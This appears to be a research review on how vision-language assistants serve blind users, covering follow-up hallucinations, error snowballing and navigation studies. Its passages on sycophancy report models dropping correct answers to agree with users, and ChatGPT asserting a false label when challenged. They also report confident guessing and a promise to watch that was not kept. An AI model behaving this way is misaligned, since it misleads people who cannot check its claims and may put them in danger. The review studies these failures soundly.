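By the standard used for first descriptions, 73.9% of follow-up answers contained nothing false, 18 percentage points below the 91.8% for descriptions. Only 56.6% of follow-up answers counted as correct, because that measure also required answers to be complete and counted abstentions and technical failures against the app. This stricter standard accounts for about half of the 35-point gap between 91.8% and 56.6%.

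The one-sentence limit also helped the descriptions, because a longer text has more opportunities for error. If each sentence has the same probability *q* of containing nothing false, and errors are independent, then

P(nothing false in *n* sentences) = *q*ⁿ

If each sentence independently had a 91.8% chance of containing no false statements, a five-sentence description would be free of them about 65% of the time. The 91.8% figure therefore can't be applied to Be My AI's first descriptions, which are several sentences long. WanderGuide used the same model for longer descriptions, and 71% of them had no errors, although its pictures were also harder to interpret. VisionPal's answers had no length limit, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

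Descriptions are also easier to get right because they can leave out difficult details. A description such as "a white box of tablets" can be correct without the model reading the small print, but the user may then ask about the dose, which is printed there. Excluding questions about text lowers the share of answers containing something false from 26% to 19%, compared with 8% of descriptions. Difficult text therefore explains only part of the gap.

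The study doesn't show that being in a conversation makes a model less accurate, because Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues didn't ask the same question about the same photo twice, once by itself and once after a description. Other teams have tested some of the possible causes.

### Training that rewards plausible answers

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think the main cause is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer a confident guess to "I'm not sure", the model learns to guess. Under the earlier rule for when an app should answer, if a wrong answer carries no penalty (*c* = 0), answering is worthwhile at any level of confidence.

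They didn't test this explanation, but there is some evidence for it in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before this stage of training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards, the match was much worse. Those questions were about text, so the result may not apply to photos.

Tests with pictures show that models often answer despite internal signs that they should not. In one model, He and Chen found signs that a question was unanswerable even when the model was about to answer it. *TRAPSBench* (2026) also concludes that vision-language models encode restraint but fail to express it. Training that discourages models from declining to answer could explain both findings, but neither study isolates the effect of that training.

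The same trained model also wrote VisionPal's accurate descriptions, which weakens this explanation. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that training may reward plausible guesses more when a model answers questions than when it describes pictures. That is possible, but the one-sentence limit and the harder questions could produce the same pattern. Training a model to express uncertainty also wouldn't help with a misread dose unless the model had some sign of the error.

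### Mistakes carried over from earlier text

A model may also rely too much on text already written about the picture. For example, once the first description has mentioned the imaginary lift in the hotel lobby, later answers may build on it.

*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) set up a similar exchange, in which a model answered a question about a picture after researchers had planted a false statement in the conversation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the idea to conversations of six questions. They tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations about unedited photos. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models, including ByteDance's Seed-1.6:

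| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seed-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A basic fact, such as what an object is | 67.95 | 62.25 | 65.60 |
| 2. A finer detail or a position | 38.95 | 34.95 | 37.80 |
| 3. A question that assumes something false | 46.70 | 50.95 | 69.25 |
| 4. A question about the false detail, calling it "it" | 51.85 | 24.25 | 63.95 |
| 5. A question that reasons from the false detail | 49.35 | 10.60 | 62.55 |
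| 6. A request to look closely at the picture again | 77.80 | 74.40 | 78.25 |

The drop between the first and second questions may occur because the second is harder, which is a simpler explanation than Jiang and colleagues' view that even a short conversation distracts a model from the picture. The later results are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only about one in ten right at the fifth question, whereas Seed-1.6 hardly declined after the third, so some models are much more prone to carrying mistakes forward than others.

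All three recovered at the sixth question, so they could still use the picture. However, an instruction to look again also hints that something is wrong, and real users wouldn't plant false details. GPT-5 scored all the answers, including its own, but its judgements agreed closely with those of three human experts.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) kept the picture and question the same and changed only an accompanying sentence. This is closer to the test the diary study lacks. On ordinary pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% with no text and 39.1% with a detailed false sentence. On pictures of deliberately odd scenes, its score fell from 26.3% to 7.9%, even though the model was instructed to prioritize the picture.

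The size of the effect depended on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them for the main test, but when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Some models did better with false text than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the odd pictures rose from 8.6% to 52.3%, possibly because the sentence drew attention to the right part of the scene. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes corrected misleading text about a picture and sometimes accepted it.

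Lai and Huang also tried a two-step method. A model first described what it saw in relation to the question, without seeing the extra text, then compared that description with the text and answered. This raised GPT-5.1's score on the odd pictures from 7.9% to 84.2%. In the main test, the method improved five of the six models, but the sixth, Qwen3-Instruct, did better when it got everything at once. An app could do something similar by checking the photo afresh before reading the earlier conversation, although a second step would make the user wait longer. The app would also need enough of the conversation to know what "it" refers to in a follow-up question.

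Repeating mistakes from earlier in the conversation probably explains few of VisionPal's errors. More than nine in ten first descriptions contained nothing false, and conversations averaged fewer than two questions, so in most cases the model had no earlier mistake to repeat. The problem could be more serious in an app that gives long descriptions or holds half-hour conversations.

### Agreement with the user

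A model can also give up a correct answer to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. For pictures, *PENDULUM* (2025) defines sycophancy as contradicting the visual evidence to agree with what the user believes or suggests.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured this with questions about clocks, medical images, maths diagrams and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then suggested a wrong answer in the next message and asked it to reconsider. They did this in five ways, ranging from simply stating the wrong answer to claiming that an authority or other people supported it. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer this often:

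- Grok 4.2: 10.78%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 23.64%
- GPT-5.4-Mini: 43.98%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 51.23%
- Mistral Small 4: 54.49%

Stating a wrong answer plainly often had more effect than stating it forcefully. GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the wrong answer 68.13% of the time when the user simply stated it, but only 23.90% of the time when the user expressed strong conviction. A blind user who mentions an assumption in passing, such as "The blue bottle is the shampoo", before asking how to use it might not realise that this has influenced the answer.

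The experiment is good evidence that models can abandon correct observations. It doesn't measure how often blind users cause this, because most of them are asking for information they don't have, so they have no wrong answer to insist on. In the diary study, verification questions are the most likely to suggest an answer, as in "Is there orange juice?" VisionPal answered 68.3% of them correctly, compared with 57.9% of identification questions. The two types differ in difficulty, but these figures give no sign that suggesting an answer did much harm. When the app failed to report the mould on the cheese, it may have been giving the answer the user hoped for, or it may not have detected the mould.

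In interviews for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), users of the commercial app Be My AI reported similar errors. They said it sometimes invented details and misjudged people's age or gender. The interviews can't separate the causes of these errors.

### Nine behaviours for a better assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that describing pictures and assisting someone are different skills. They propose nine behaviours that would make a model a better assistant:

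| Behaviour | What the app would do |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual language | Call a pizza a pizza, without adding that it looks delicious |
| Agreed ways of communicating | Ask early on whether the user prefers short or long descriptions |
| Working towards a goal | Find out what she wants to do in the kitchen before describing it |
| Help with the picture | Ask her to turn a can slowly until she hears a sound |
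| Best-effort answers | Name a probable chocolate cake and tell her to check the label for nuts |
| Awareness of the situation | Switch to listening mode when her hands are busy |
| Privacy protection | Warn her that an address is in view and suggest how to move the camera |
| Openness about uncertainty | Give its confidence that fruit is ripe and suggest checking by touch and smell |
| Handing over | Refer her to a specialist when it lacks the necessary knowledge |

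Seven of these recommendations are based at least partly on what participants did or requested. For example, the Paralympic athlete disliked hearing that a place had a "warm setting" and found such language manipulative. Another participant wanted the app to say that it couldn't be sure but could offer a probable answer. The recommendations on privacy and handing over come only from earlier research.

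To encourage these behaviours, the team suggests that companies could train models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants, developers could describe the behaviours in an app's instructions to its model, and users could adjust them in the app's settings. VisionPal's model received none of these instructions, so the study doesn't show whether they would reduce errors.

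Some of the recommendations could also conflict. If the app gave best-effort answers, it would decline fewer questions, but it would make more false statements unless it could estimate its own uncertainty well. Asking about the user's goal could prevent an irrelevant answer, but would annoy users who already think the app needs too much prompting.

*From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation technology, recommends five behaviours very similar to those in the diary study and describes reliability as a bigger obstacle than capability. Its wording is so close to the diary study's that it shouldn't count as independent support.

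### How far the 2024 figures still apply

In the diary study, conducted in late 2024, VisionPal used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies have since replaced that model several times, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with a newer one. The study's rates of false answers, 26% overall and 46% for questions about text, are probably higher than those of the best current apps.

Two results support this. GPT-4.1 scored high on good product photos in the test by Garg and colleagues, and GPT-5 scored high in Jang and Kim's test. But GPT-4.1 did much worse on flawed photos, and naming a product is easier than reading the instructions on the back.

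Newer models don't improve steadily on every weakness. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same overall (25.98, 25.84 and 27.68), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (32.84 and 32.19). The models that gave in to users in Islam and colleagues' experiment were also from 2026, although several were smaller, cheaper versions. None of these tests used blind people's own follow-up questions, so their results can't replace the 26% figure.

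The difference in accuracy between first descriptions and follow-up answers will probably remain even as models improve and these figures become outdated. Users will still tend to ask about details the description left out, such as small print and half-hidden objects.

The diary study barely covered questions about location, but *CueClash* (2026), a more recent test run in November, covers how objects are arranged in three dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% on 600 questions about pictures, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 79.3%. When the researchers gave Claude the objects' ground coordinates instead of a picture, its score rose to 95.5%, so most of its errors seem to come from locating objects in the picture rather than from reasoning about their positions.

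## Directions, distances and moving scenes

Suppose the app correctly tells the traveller in the hotel lobby that the lift is on her right. To reach it, she also needs to know how far to turn, how far to walk and what is in the way, and all of this must still be true when she gets there.

Many answers leave out most of the directions and distances. In one of the videos that Li and colleagues used, someone asks the way to the nearest entrance, and the original answer is "That's exactly the right way as the video shows." The team rewrote it to direct her straight down the corridor and through the doorway, passing a staff member on her left. She could follow that, but it gives no distance, and the staff member may have left by the time she gets there.

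*VLAN* (2026) compares guidance for several kinds of user. For blind users, a model had to give distances in steps, directions as clock positions, and explicit warnings about risks. Llama 3.2, a small open model from 2024, succeeded in 18.3% of these tasks, compared with 55.8% for the kind of user whose guidance was closest to ordinary route directions. Larger models would probably score higher for both kinds of user, so the gap is more informative than the scores themselves.

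### How precise a direction has to be

Each hour on a clock face covers 30 degrees, so even a correct clock direction can be up to 15 degrees off. If the traveller walks a distance *D* in a direction that is wrong by an angle *e*, she ends up to one side of her target by about

sideways error = *D* × sin(*e*).

If the direction she is given is off by 15 degrees, a blind person walking to a chair two metres away ends up half a metre to one side and can still reach it. If she is walking to a lift ten metres away, the same error puts her 2.6 metres to one side, and she could be at a different door.

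A correct direction also goes out of date as she walks. If an object is at distance *D* and angle *a* to her right, and she walks straight ahead for a distance *x*, its new angle is

new angle = arctan(*D* × sin(*a*) / (*D* × cos(*a*) − *x*)).

A lift five metres away at one o'clock is 30 degrees to a blind user's right. After she walks three metres straight ahead, it is 62 degrees to her right, at about two o'clock, so the original description is out of date. Descriptions of moving people and luggage trolleys go out of date even faster.

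Warnings leave even less time. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that speak unprompted, requires a model to warn a blind user about any obstacle within three metres and to stay silent if the path is clear for at least five metres. A user walking at one metre per second would reach an obstacle three metres away before a ten-word warning ended.

### Directions from a single picture

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, asked people to judge how well models guide blind pedestrians. Another version of the work has a more direct title, *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*

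The team started with photos of pavements and rooms. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote requests that a blind person might make, such as to enter a particular shop or pick up the red fruit. Then 24 sighted people checked and added to these. The resulting 4,979 requests are plausible, but blind people didn't write them.

Open models then answered the requests, and GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in a fixed format. Each rewritten answer described the scene, named the main obstacles and gave step-by-step instructions with clock directions and distances.

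Eight blind and low-vision people judged answers over two rounds. In the first, six people in face-to-face interviews rated how afraid an answer would make them, whether they could act on it, and whether it was sufficient and concise. Four people, including two from the first round, took part in the second online, using screen readers.

A blind person can judge whether an instruction is clear enough to follow, but usually not whether it matches the photo. The team therefore had 25 sighted people rate answers on seven criteria, including the accuracy of directions and distances. On the five-point scale for directions, 5 meant no errors and 4 meant one, so someone following an answer rated 4 could still walk into a road.

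Kim and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to give precise directions and distances. The sighted raters found hallucinations in nearly 1,000 answers, though the team also counted repetition and steps in the wrong order as hallucinations. The raters still judged most answers entirely safe and actionable. The safety question was about the actions in an answer, so "turn left and walk five steps" could get the highest safety rating even if the shop was on the right.

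The fixed format doesn't prevent such errors. One answer that the team presents as an improvement includes the instruction "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", but ten o'clock is on the left. A blind pedestrian, unable to check by looking, would have to guess which half was correct.

These ratings don't reliably show which model describes scenes best, because GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers before the sighted people rated them. Each score therefore reflects both the original model's answer and the rewrite.

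The team also tested whether automatic scores could replace human judges. Such scores are a cheap way for developers to compare models, and most of them measure how closely a text matches a picture. The team measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means the automatic score and the people rank every pair of texts in the same order, and a tau of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

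| Automatic score | Agreement on general captions | Agreement with blind and low-vision users |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| PAC score | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| BLIP score | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| BLIP score after the team's extra training | 0.52 | 0.10 |

A tau of 0.10 means that the answer users prefer gets the higher score in about 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. The ratings may be part of the problem, since they came from only eight people and many of the overall scores were 4, which left few differences for an automatic score to predict. Still, a developer who chose between two models by CLIP score would learn little about which one these users preferred.

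### Live video with people on the move

Live video should help with directions that go out of date. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tried it with six blind people and two people with low vision in and around a university building.

The team prepared nine tasks. Five had a specific aim:

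- sorting four spray bottles by brand and scent
- picking out the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories
- finding an umbrella in a room
- finding the stairs or lift from a corridor
- finding a sheltered bench outdoors.

The other four had general aims: learning what was on a souvenir cup, comparing two spice bottles, getting an impression of an atrium's design, and learning enough about the surroundings to tell a taxi driver where to stop. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when necessary. They wanted to observe how people used the system and didn't report how many tasks each person completed.

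ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the answer was in view. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had 70% cocoa. When glare hid a label, it asked another participant to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the label aloud.

ChatGPT's general knowledge helped when people had general aims. For example, it explained that a baseball on the cup probably stood for the city's team. But relying on general knowledge was harmful when someone wanted a specific fact. Asked about the calories in the juice cartons, ChatGPT gave a typical figure of 150 to 170 per serving and suggested checking the label, but the apple juices in the task had 100 and 35.

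One participant was holding two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which ChatGPT identified correctly. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and asserted that the label read "peppermint citrus".

The worst problems came when people or objects moved. All eight participants tried to get a running description, but none succeeded, because ChatGPT spoke only in reply to them. It said it would tell one man when the main label on a spice bottle was visible, but he turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. A woman had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

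An app's silence is especially risky after a promise to watch for obstacles, because a user who believes the promise may take silence to mean that the way is clear.

The directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman there was a staircase behind her, though her camera was pointing forwards and there was no staircase. It sent another towards a lift behind a wooden door, then said it had assumed this from "typical building layouts". It also lost track of where people had been, telling one participant to turn round and go back when she had already turned round.

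ChatGPT often asked participants to look for signs or doors themselves, and suggested that one woman ask somebody nearby. Several participants told it they were blind, but this usually made little difference. It also encouraged people who were going the wrong way with remarks such as "You're almost there!" One participant pointed out that somebody could hear this just before stepping off an edge.

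Some descriptions helped when participants combined them with their own skills. When a woman with some sight in one eye couldn't make out a building's glass doors, ChatGPT directed her towards the bright area. She headed for it while listening for people coming in, and found the entrance. In corridors, participants with canes asked about lifts and signs, and seldom about obstacles that the cane would find.

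Newer systems may have fixed some of this. Google DeepMind's Visual Interpreter responds as the camera view moves. *TouchScribe* (2026) describes WorldScribe, a research system that also gives live descriptions without waiting for a question. WorldScribe uses a fast detector for single words and a slower language model for full sentences. But more frequent descriptions wouldn't correct a report of a staircase that isn't there, or help a model track which way the user has turned.

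### Adding a detector and a depth sensor

*ObjectFinder* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable system that measures where an object is. The user wears glasses with a colour camera and a depth sensor, bone-conduction headphones, and a waist bag with a small computer and two buttons. A blind co-designer worked with the team through four rounds of changes.

The user says "Find" and the name of an object, then presses a button to confirm. An object detector called YOLO-World then looks for the object. It accepts new names, unlike older detectors, which recognise only a fixed list of things. Like DRAGON, the software matches words by meaning, so a request for a couch will match "sofa" on the current list. If nothing on the list is close enough, the software adds the new word and restarts the detector. Preparing the detector for a new room took almost two minutes on the prototype's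 small computer.

She then turns her head to scan the room. When the detector finds the object, a sound signals her to stop, and she hears the object's distance and clock direction. Detecting the object takes about half a second, and locating it takes another 1.1 seconds.

To measure the distance, another program traces the object's outline, and the software averages the depth readings inside it:

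distance = sum of depth readings inside the outline / number of pixels inside it.

The outline is important because a detector's box also contains background. Suppose a fan two metres away fills half of its box and the rest is a wall five metres away. Averaging the distances over the whole box would put the fan at 3.5 metres.

Participants still felt that the distances were too long. The sensor measured from the user's head, while they thought of distance along the floor. If the glasses are 1.2 metres higher than a coffee table that is 1.5 metres away along the floor, the straight line between them is 1.9 metres. At six metres, the difference almost disappears. Liu and colleagues suggest correcting it with the phone's or glasses' tilt sensor:

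distance along the floor = measured distance × cos(downward angle).

The clock directions can be wrong because the software measures them on the flat picture. It draws a line from the middle of the picture's bottom edge to the object's centre and uses the line's angle, which depends on how high the object appears. In a picture 640 pixels wide with a 70-degree view, an object 160 pixels left of centre is about 19 degrees to the user's left. The line's angle is 34 degrees if the object is 240 pixels above the bottom edge, but 69 degrees if it is only 60 pixels above it. Something on the floor can therefore seem much further to the side than it is, which may be one reason participants sometimes got the wrong left or right direction.

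Once ObjectFinder has located the object, the user can press a button for a route to it or a description of what is around it, or ask her own questions. GPT-4 writes the replies from the saved picture in about 3.5 seconds. Routes and descriptions averaged 63 words, which take 25 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute. The user stands still for the first reply, so it doesn't go out of date while she listens. But after a few steps, the object may leave the camera's view, and the system may not be able to update the route.

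A map can fill that gap because it includes places the camera can't see. It would have shown whether there was a lift behind the wooden door in the ChatGPT study. But it won't include a suitcase left in the corridor this morning. A system that helps someone walk any distance therefore needs a map for the route, a detector and depth sensor for what is nearby now, and a language model to put the results into words.

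### How ObjectFinder did in two small rooms

Eight legally blind people tried ObjectFinder in an office of about 8 square metres and a living room of about 16. In each room they looked for three pieces of furniture and three smaller objects. They explored by touch, without canes, while a sighted volunteer kept them safe.

Participants also used a version of ObjectFinder with an older detector that recognised only a fixed list of objects. They found 47 of 48 objects with ObjectFinder and 43 of 48 with the older detector. When they asked for a route, finding an object took 71 seconds on average with ObjectFinder and 79 with the older detector, but times varied so much that this difference means little. They also rated their own performance better with ObjectFinder, at 4.69 compared with 7.25, where lower is better.

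The older version was at a disadvantage because two of the six objects in each room weren't on its list. ObjectFinder also had an advantage it would lack elsewhere, because the team had set the detector's confidence threshold by testing it on the same objects in the same rooms. Nobody searched by touch alone, so the trial can't show how much time either version saved in rooms this small.

The comparison with commercial apps is weaker still. Participants had already explored the living room with the prototypes before they used Be My AI and Google's Lookout, which announces objects as it detects them, to look for a fan and a teapot there. Liu and colleagues used the apps to prompt discussion and considered a direct comparison outside the study's scope.

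One participant said that Be My AI gave no distances, so he had less sense of where things were. Three praised its detail. Half disliked Lookout's frequent mistakes, which included calling a teapot a helmet. Several valued being able to tell ObjectFinder what they wanted to find.

In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that most participants felt more independent with ObjectFinder and preferred it for finding objects. The summary of the 2026 version omits these findings, which is sensible because participants used the two apps only briefly.

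The most serious problem was that the system could overlook a coffee table on the way to the sofa. Four participants mentioned this, and one said she would have walked into the table if she hadn't known it was there. A white cane would probably have found it at once, but the camera sat at eye level with a limited view downwards, and participants weren't used to lowering their heads to look for obstacles.

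Liu and colleagues later gave the saved pictures and instructions to two newer models. Two people then judged all the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Measure | GPT-4V (used in the trial) | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with correct directions | 79.8% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Routes that would avoid obstacles | 77.4% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Routes specific enough to follow | 82.3% | 86.3% | 89.5% |
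| Correct positions in descriptions | 82.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Described objects that weren't there | 10.7% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Correct answers to open questions | 80.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The newer models, both from 2025, were much better at describing where things were than at planning a safe way to reach them. Claude Opus 4 got 96.3% of positions right, but about one in eight of its routes would have led to a collision. If each route carries the same independent risk, the chance of following five routes without a collision is about 52% (0.879⁵). Planning a route is harder because the model has to notice every obstacle, including ones the user didn't ask about.

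Nobody walked the newer models' routes. A real user would have a cane and could stop when something seemed wrong, so a bad route wouldn't always cause an accident.

### Guidance by beeps

Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard, guides people with beeps instead of descriptions. It uses the phone's camera, GPS and motion sensors, plus lidar on phones that have it, to work out where the user can walk. The beeps seem to come from the left or right to steer the user along that path. The app measures how closely each user follows the beeps and adjusts the sounds to suit them as they walk.

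Most public collections of street pictures come from cars, and models trained on them often mislabel pavements and crossings. So Raymond Liu, who led the research, trained a new model for the camera software on pictures taken by people on foot.

According to *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an August 2026 article from Harvard's engineering school, 14 people from a centre for the blind tested the Mobilio app. Each used a cane with Mobilio and, separately, with Google Maps. With Mobilio, they completed an outdoor route about 13% faster and touched about 41% fewer obstacles on an indoor course. Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to the destination without major errors.

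Google Maps gives turn-by-turn directions but doesn't detect obstacles, so Mobilio's better sensing could account for much of the difference. The results therefore don't prove that beeps are better than speech. A fair test would use the same sensors and give the same guidance in words to one group and in beeps to another.

The trial is still better evidence about walking than the other studies, because people used the app while moving and the team counted their contacts with obstacles. However, the outdoor route was planned in advance, and users can't learn from beeps which of three doors is the lift or whether the café is open.

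### What providers advise and what people do

Be My AI's terms rule out using it as a mobility aid, and Google's footnote contains similar advice about Guided Vision. Chang and colleagues found that when ChatGPT's video mode started, the screen briefly showed a warning not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect users' health or safety. Screen readers couldn't read the warning, so blind users might miss it.

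Some people use descriptions to get around anyway, although this accounted for very little of VisionPal's use. The warnings are too broad to help them much, because they don't separate choosing where to go from judging whether the next step is safe. A mistake about a staircase could make the traveller fall, which is more serious than the minute she might lose if the description is wrong about where the lift is.

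One participant in the ChatGPT study, who has been blind since birth, combined the app's descriptions with what he could hear. He treats such tools as aids that are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills".

The trials support using descriptions to decide where to go, but not to check that the way is safe. People have used descriptions to find objects in small rooms, locate an entrance and choose a destination, usually while standing still to listen. No trial showed that spoken descriptions reduce collisions, and the coffee table example shows that they may omit what matters most. The best evidence of fewer collisions comes from Mobilio, whose users carried a cane throughout.

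## Descriptions that anticipate what the user wants to know

When a blind user asks "What is in front of me?", an app can predict what she wants to know or prompt her to specify it. Researchers call a description based on such a prediction "context-aware". Neither is needed if she states her purpose, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that people usually ask their question without doing so. WanderGuide's buttons let users choose how detailed a description is, but not what it covers.

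Guessing what the user wants to know saves her time if the guess is right, but gives her a description she has no use for if it is wrong. Asking a clarifying question first makes an unhelpful description less likely, but she has to listen to the question, reply and wait again. The better choice depends on how often the guess would be right and how easily she would notice a wrong one.

### Guessing from other people's questions

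People who photograph similar things often want to know similar things. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, used this idea to shape the first description of a photo. They started with 600 photos and questions from VizWiz and set 100 aside for testing. After they removed unusable questions, such as one about which ocean has the most hurricanes, the system had 491 photos to draw on and 92 for the test. It works in three steps:

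1. A model converts each of the 491 photos into a list of numbers, which a database stores with the question that the photographer asked.
2. When a new photo arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the four stored photos whose numbers are most similar.
3. The software adds the four questions to the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes the description. The model should use them as a guide and ignore any that conflict with the picture.

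In one example, the new photo shows a tube of hair cream. Of the four retrieved questions, two are "What is this?", one is about the contents of a bottle, and one is about the instructions on a shampoo bottle. The resulting description names the product, gives the amount in the tube and adds that the usage instructions aren't visible, which could save the user from asking about them. The ordinary description, which Gemini wrote without the questions, instead mentions the surface under the tube and the colour of the lettering. Both descriptions are just over 40 words long.

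Three researchers judged whether each description answered the question that the photographer had really asked, which the model never received. The context-aware descriptions did so for 70 of the 92 photos (76.1%) and the ordinary ones for 58 (63.0%). The results overlap as follows:

| Which description answered the question | Photos |
|---|---|
| Both | 57 |
| Only the context-aware one | 13 |
| Only the ordinary one | 1 |
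| Neither | 21 |

The paper gives 14 for the second row, but only 13 fits its totals. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur in about one in 500 such tests. This is good evidence that earlier questions help. The gain is limited because any decent description answers "What is this?" and because the ordinary version was also instructed to prioritise what the user most likely needed.

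The evidence on preference is harder to interpret. The labellers preferred the context-aware description for 50 photos and the ordinary one for 19, and chose neither for the other 23. For a share *p* of *n* comparisons, the margin of error at the 95% level is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

The labellers preferred the context-aware version for 50 of the 92 photos, or 54.3%, with a margin of error of 10.2 percentage points. Because that range runs from about 44% to just over 64%, the test doesn't establish that people would prefer the context-aware version for most photos. But this calculation counts the 23 ties against the context-aware version. Of the 69 photos for which the labellers had a preference, they chose the context-aware version for 72%, with a range of about 62% to 83%.

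This preference came from researchers who could look at the photo and read the real question. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report that any of them was blind, or that they judged without knowing which system had written each description. Three of them labelled the first 30 photos and agreed on criteria, and two labelled the rest. Their main criterion was whether the description answered the question, so the preferences largely repeat the accuracy result. A blind listener might also care how long she had to wait for the answer, which the test didn't measure.

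A context-aware description can include the detail a user wants and still get it wrong if the model misreads the photo. When one photo showed a thermostat set to 75 degrees, the context-aware description gave 77 and the ordinary one gave 73. The method also predicts what people in general ask, so it may omit a fact that a user with a rare allergy needs but none of the four earlier photographers wanted. This is one reason the team plans to build databases from each user's own questions.

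### Guessing from movement

*WorldScribe* (Chang, Liu and Guo, 2024) uses the phone's current movement, which a database of old photos can't capture, to judge how much detail the user wants. If she turns quickly, the system names a few objects in each new scene. If she keeps the phone pointed at the same scene, it takes this as a sign of interest and gives her details.

She can also say what she is looking for, such as a silver laptop on a desk. GPT-4 turns her words into a list of objects to detect and decides which properties, such as colour or position, deserve more detail. The system then chooses pictures from the live video, for example when the phone has turned by 30 degrees or when the same objects have stayed in view for five frames. It sends each one to three models at once:

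| Model | Average delay | Output | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO World | 0.1 seconds | Names of objects | 19.1% |
| Moondream | 2.9 seconds | A short account of objects and their positions | 13.1% |
| GPT-4V | 8.8 seconds | Detailed sentences | 15.2% |

The user hears the quick list first, then the slower descriptions only if they still match the camera's view. A user who keeps turning may therefore never hear GPT-4V's descriptions. The software reads GPT-4V's sentences aloud starting with those closest in meaning to the user's stated interest, then orders the rest by how near the objects are.

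Three blind people and three with low vision tried WorldScribe in and around a university building. They liked the switch from brief to detailed descriptions, but one warned that information he didn't need could overwhelm him. Of the 2,350 descriptions, 15.74% were wrong. For example, GPT-4V described folding chairs in an office as motorcycles, an error that gives users good reason to doubt later descriptions.

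Chang and colleagues also measured what WorldScribe left out, which few studies do. They reviewed the videos from five participants' final sessions and marked 64 objects that matched what each person had asked to hear about. WorldScribe mentioned 48 of them (75%) while they were in view. It missed some objects that were partly hidden, and it missed others because it was still describing the previous scene.

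The ranking also had errors. When one man asked to hear about people, the first sentence was about a ceiling light "above the person", because the software had matched the word "person" in a sentence about the light. The team judged the order correct for 97 of 120 descriptions. But they counted a description as correct if it was relevant to the user's interest or if its object was the nearest, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system followed the user's interest.

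Standing still is also ambiguous, since a person may stop because a painting interests her, because she is lost, or because she is waiting for the app to finish. Participants wanted to correct the system in conversation because their interests changed as they explored and were hard to express in a sentence or two.

They also wanted it to remember places and describe only what had changed on return visits. *StateScribe* (2026) describes a system that does this on familiar routes. The system has a better basis for guessing what to leave out, because the user has already heard about whatever hasn't changed.

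### When the user states a goal

When the user states a goal, there is much less guesswork about what to describe. *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (Merchant, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) paired 48 VizWiz photos with goals such as finding a TV remote or a building's entrance, then compared instructions from four sources. The first was a template that filled in the object's position in the picture, as in "The microwave is at the top left." The second was a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from the output of other programs, including an object detector and a depth estimator. The third was GPT-4 Vision, which used the photo itself, and the fourth was sighted volunteers.

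Eight sighted people rated the instructions from 1 to 7, and three blind people and one with low vision rated only their usefulness:

| Source | Correctness, sighted raters | Usefulness, sighted raters | Usefulness, blind and low-vision raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Text-only GPT-4 | 4.73 | 4.24 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 4.75 | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Sighted volunteers | 5.46 | 4.73 | 4.03 |

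The template scored within a point of both GPT-4 versions on correctness but more than two points below them on usefulness. "Top left" may correctly describe where the microwave is in the photo without helping a blind person reach it. The blind and low-vision raters' preference for GPT-4 Vision over the volunteers is much less certain, because there were only four raters and their ratings varied widely. The volunteers also had no training in guiding blind people.

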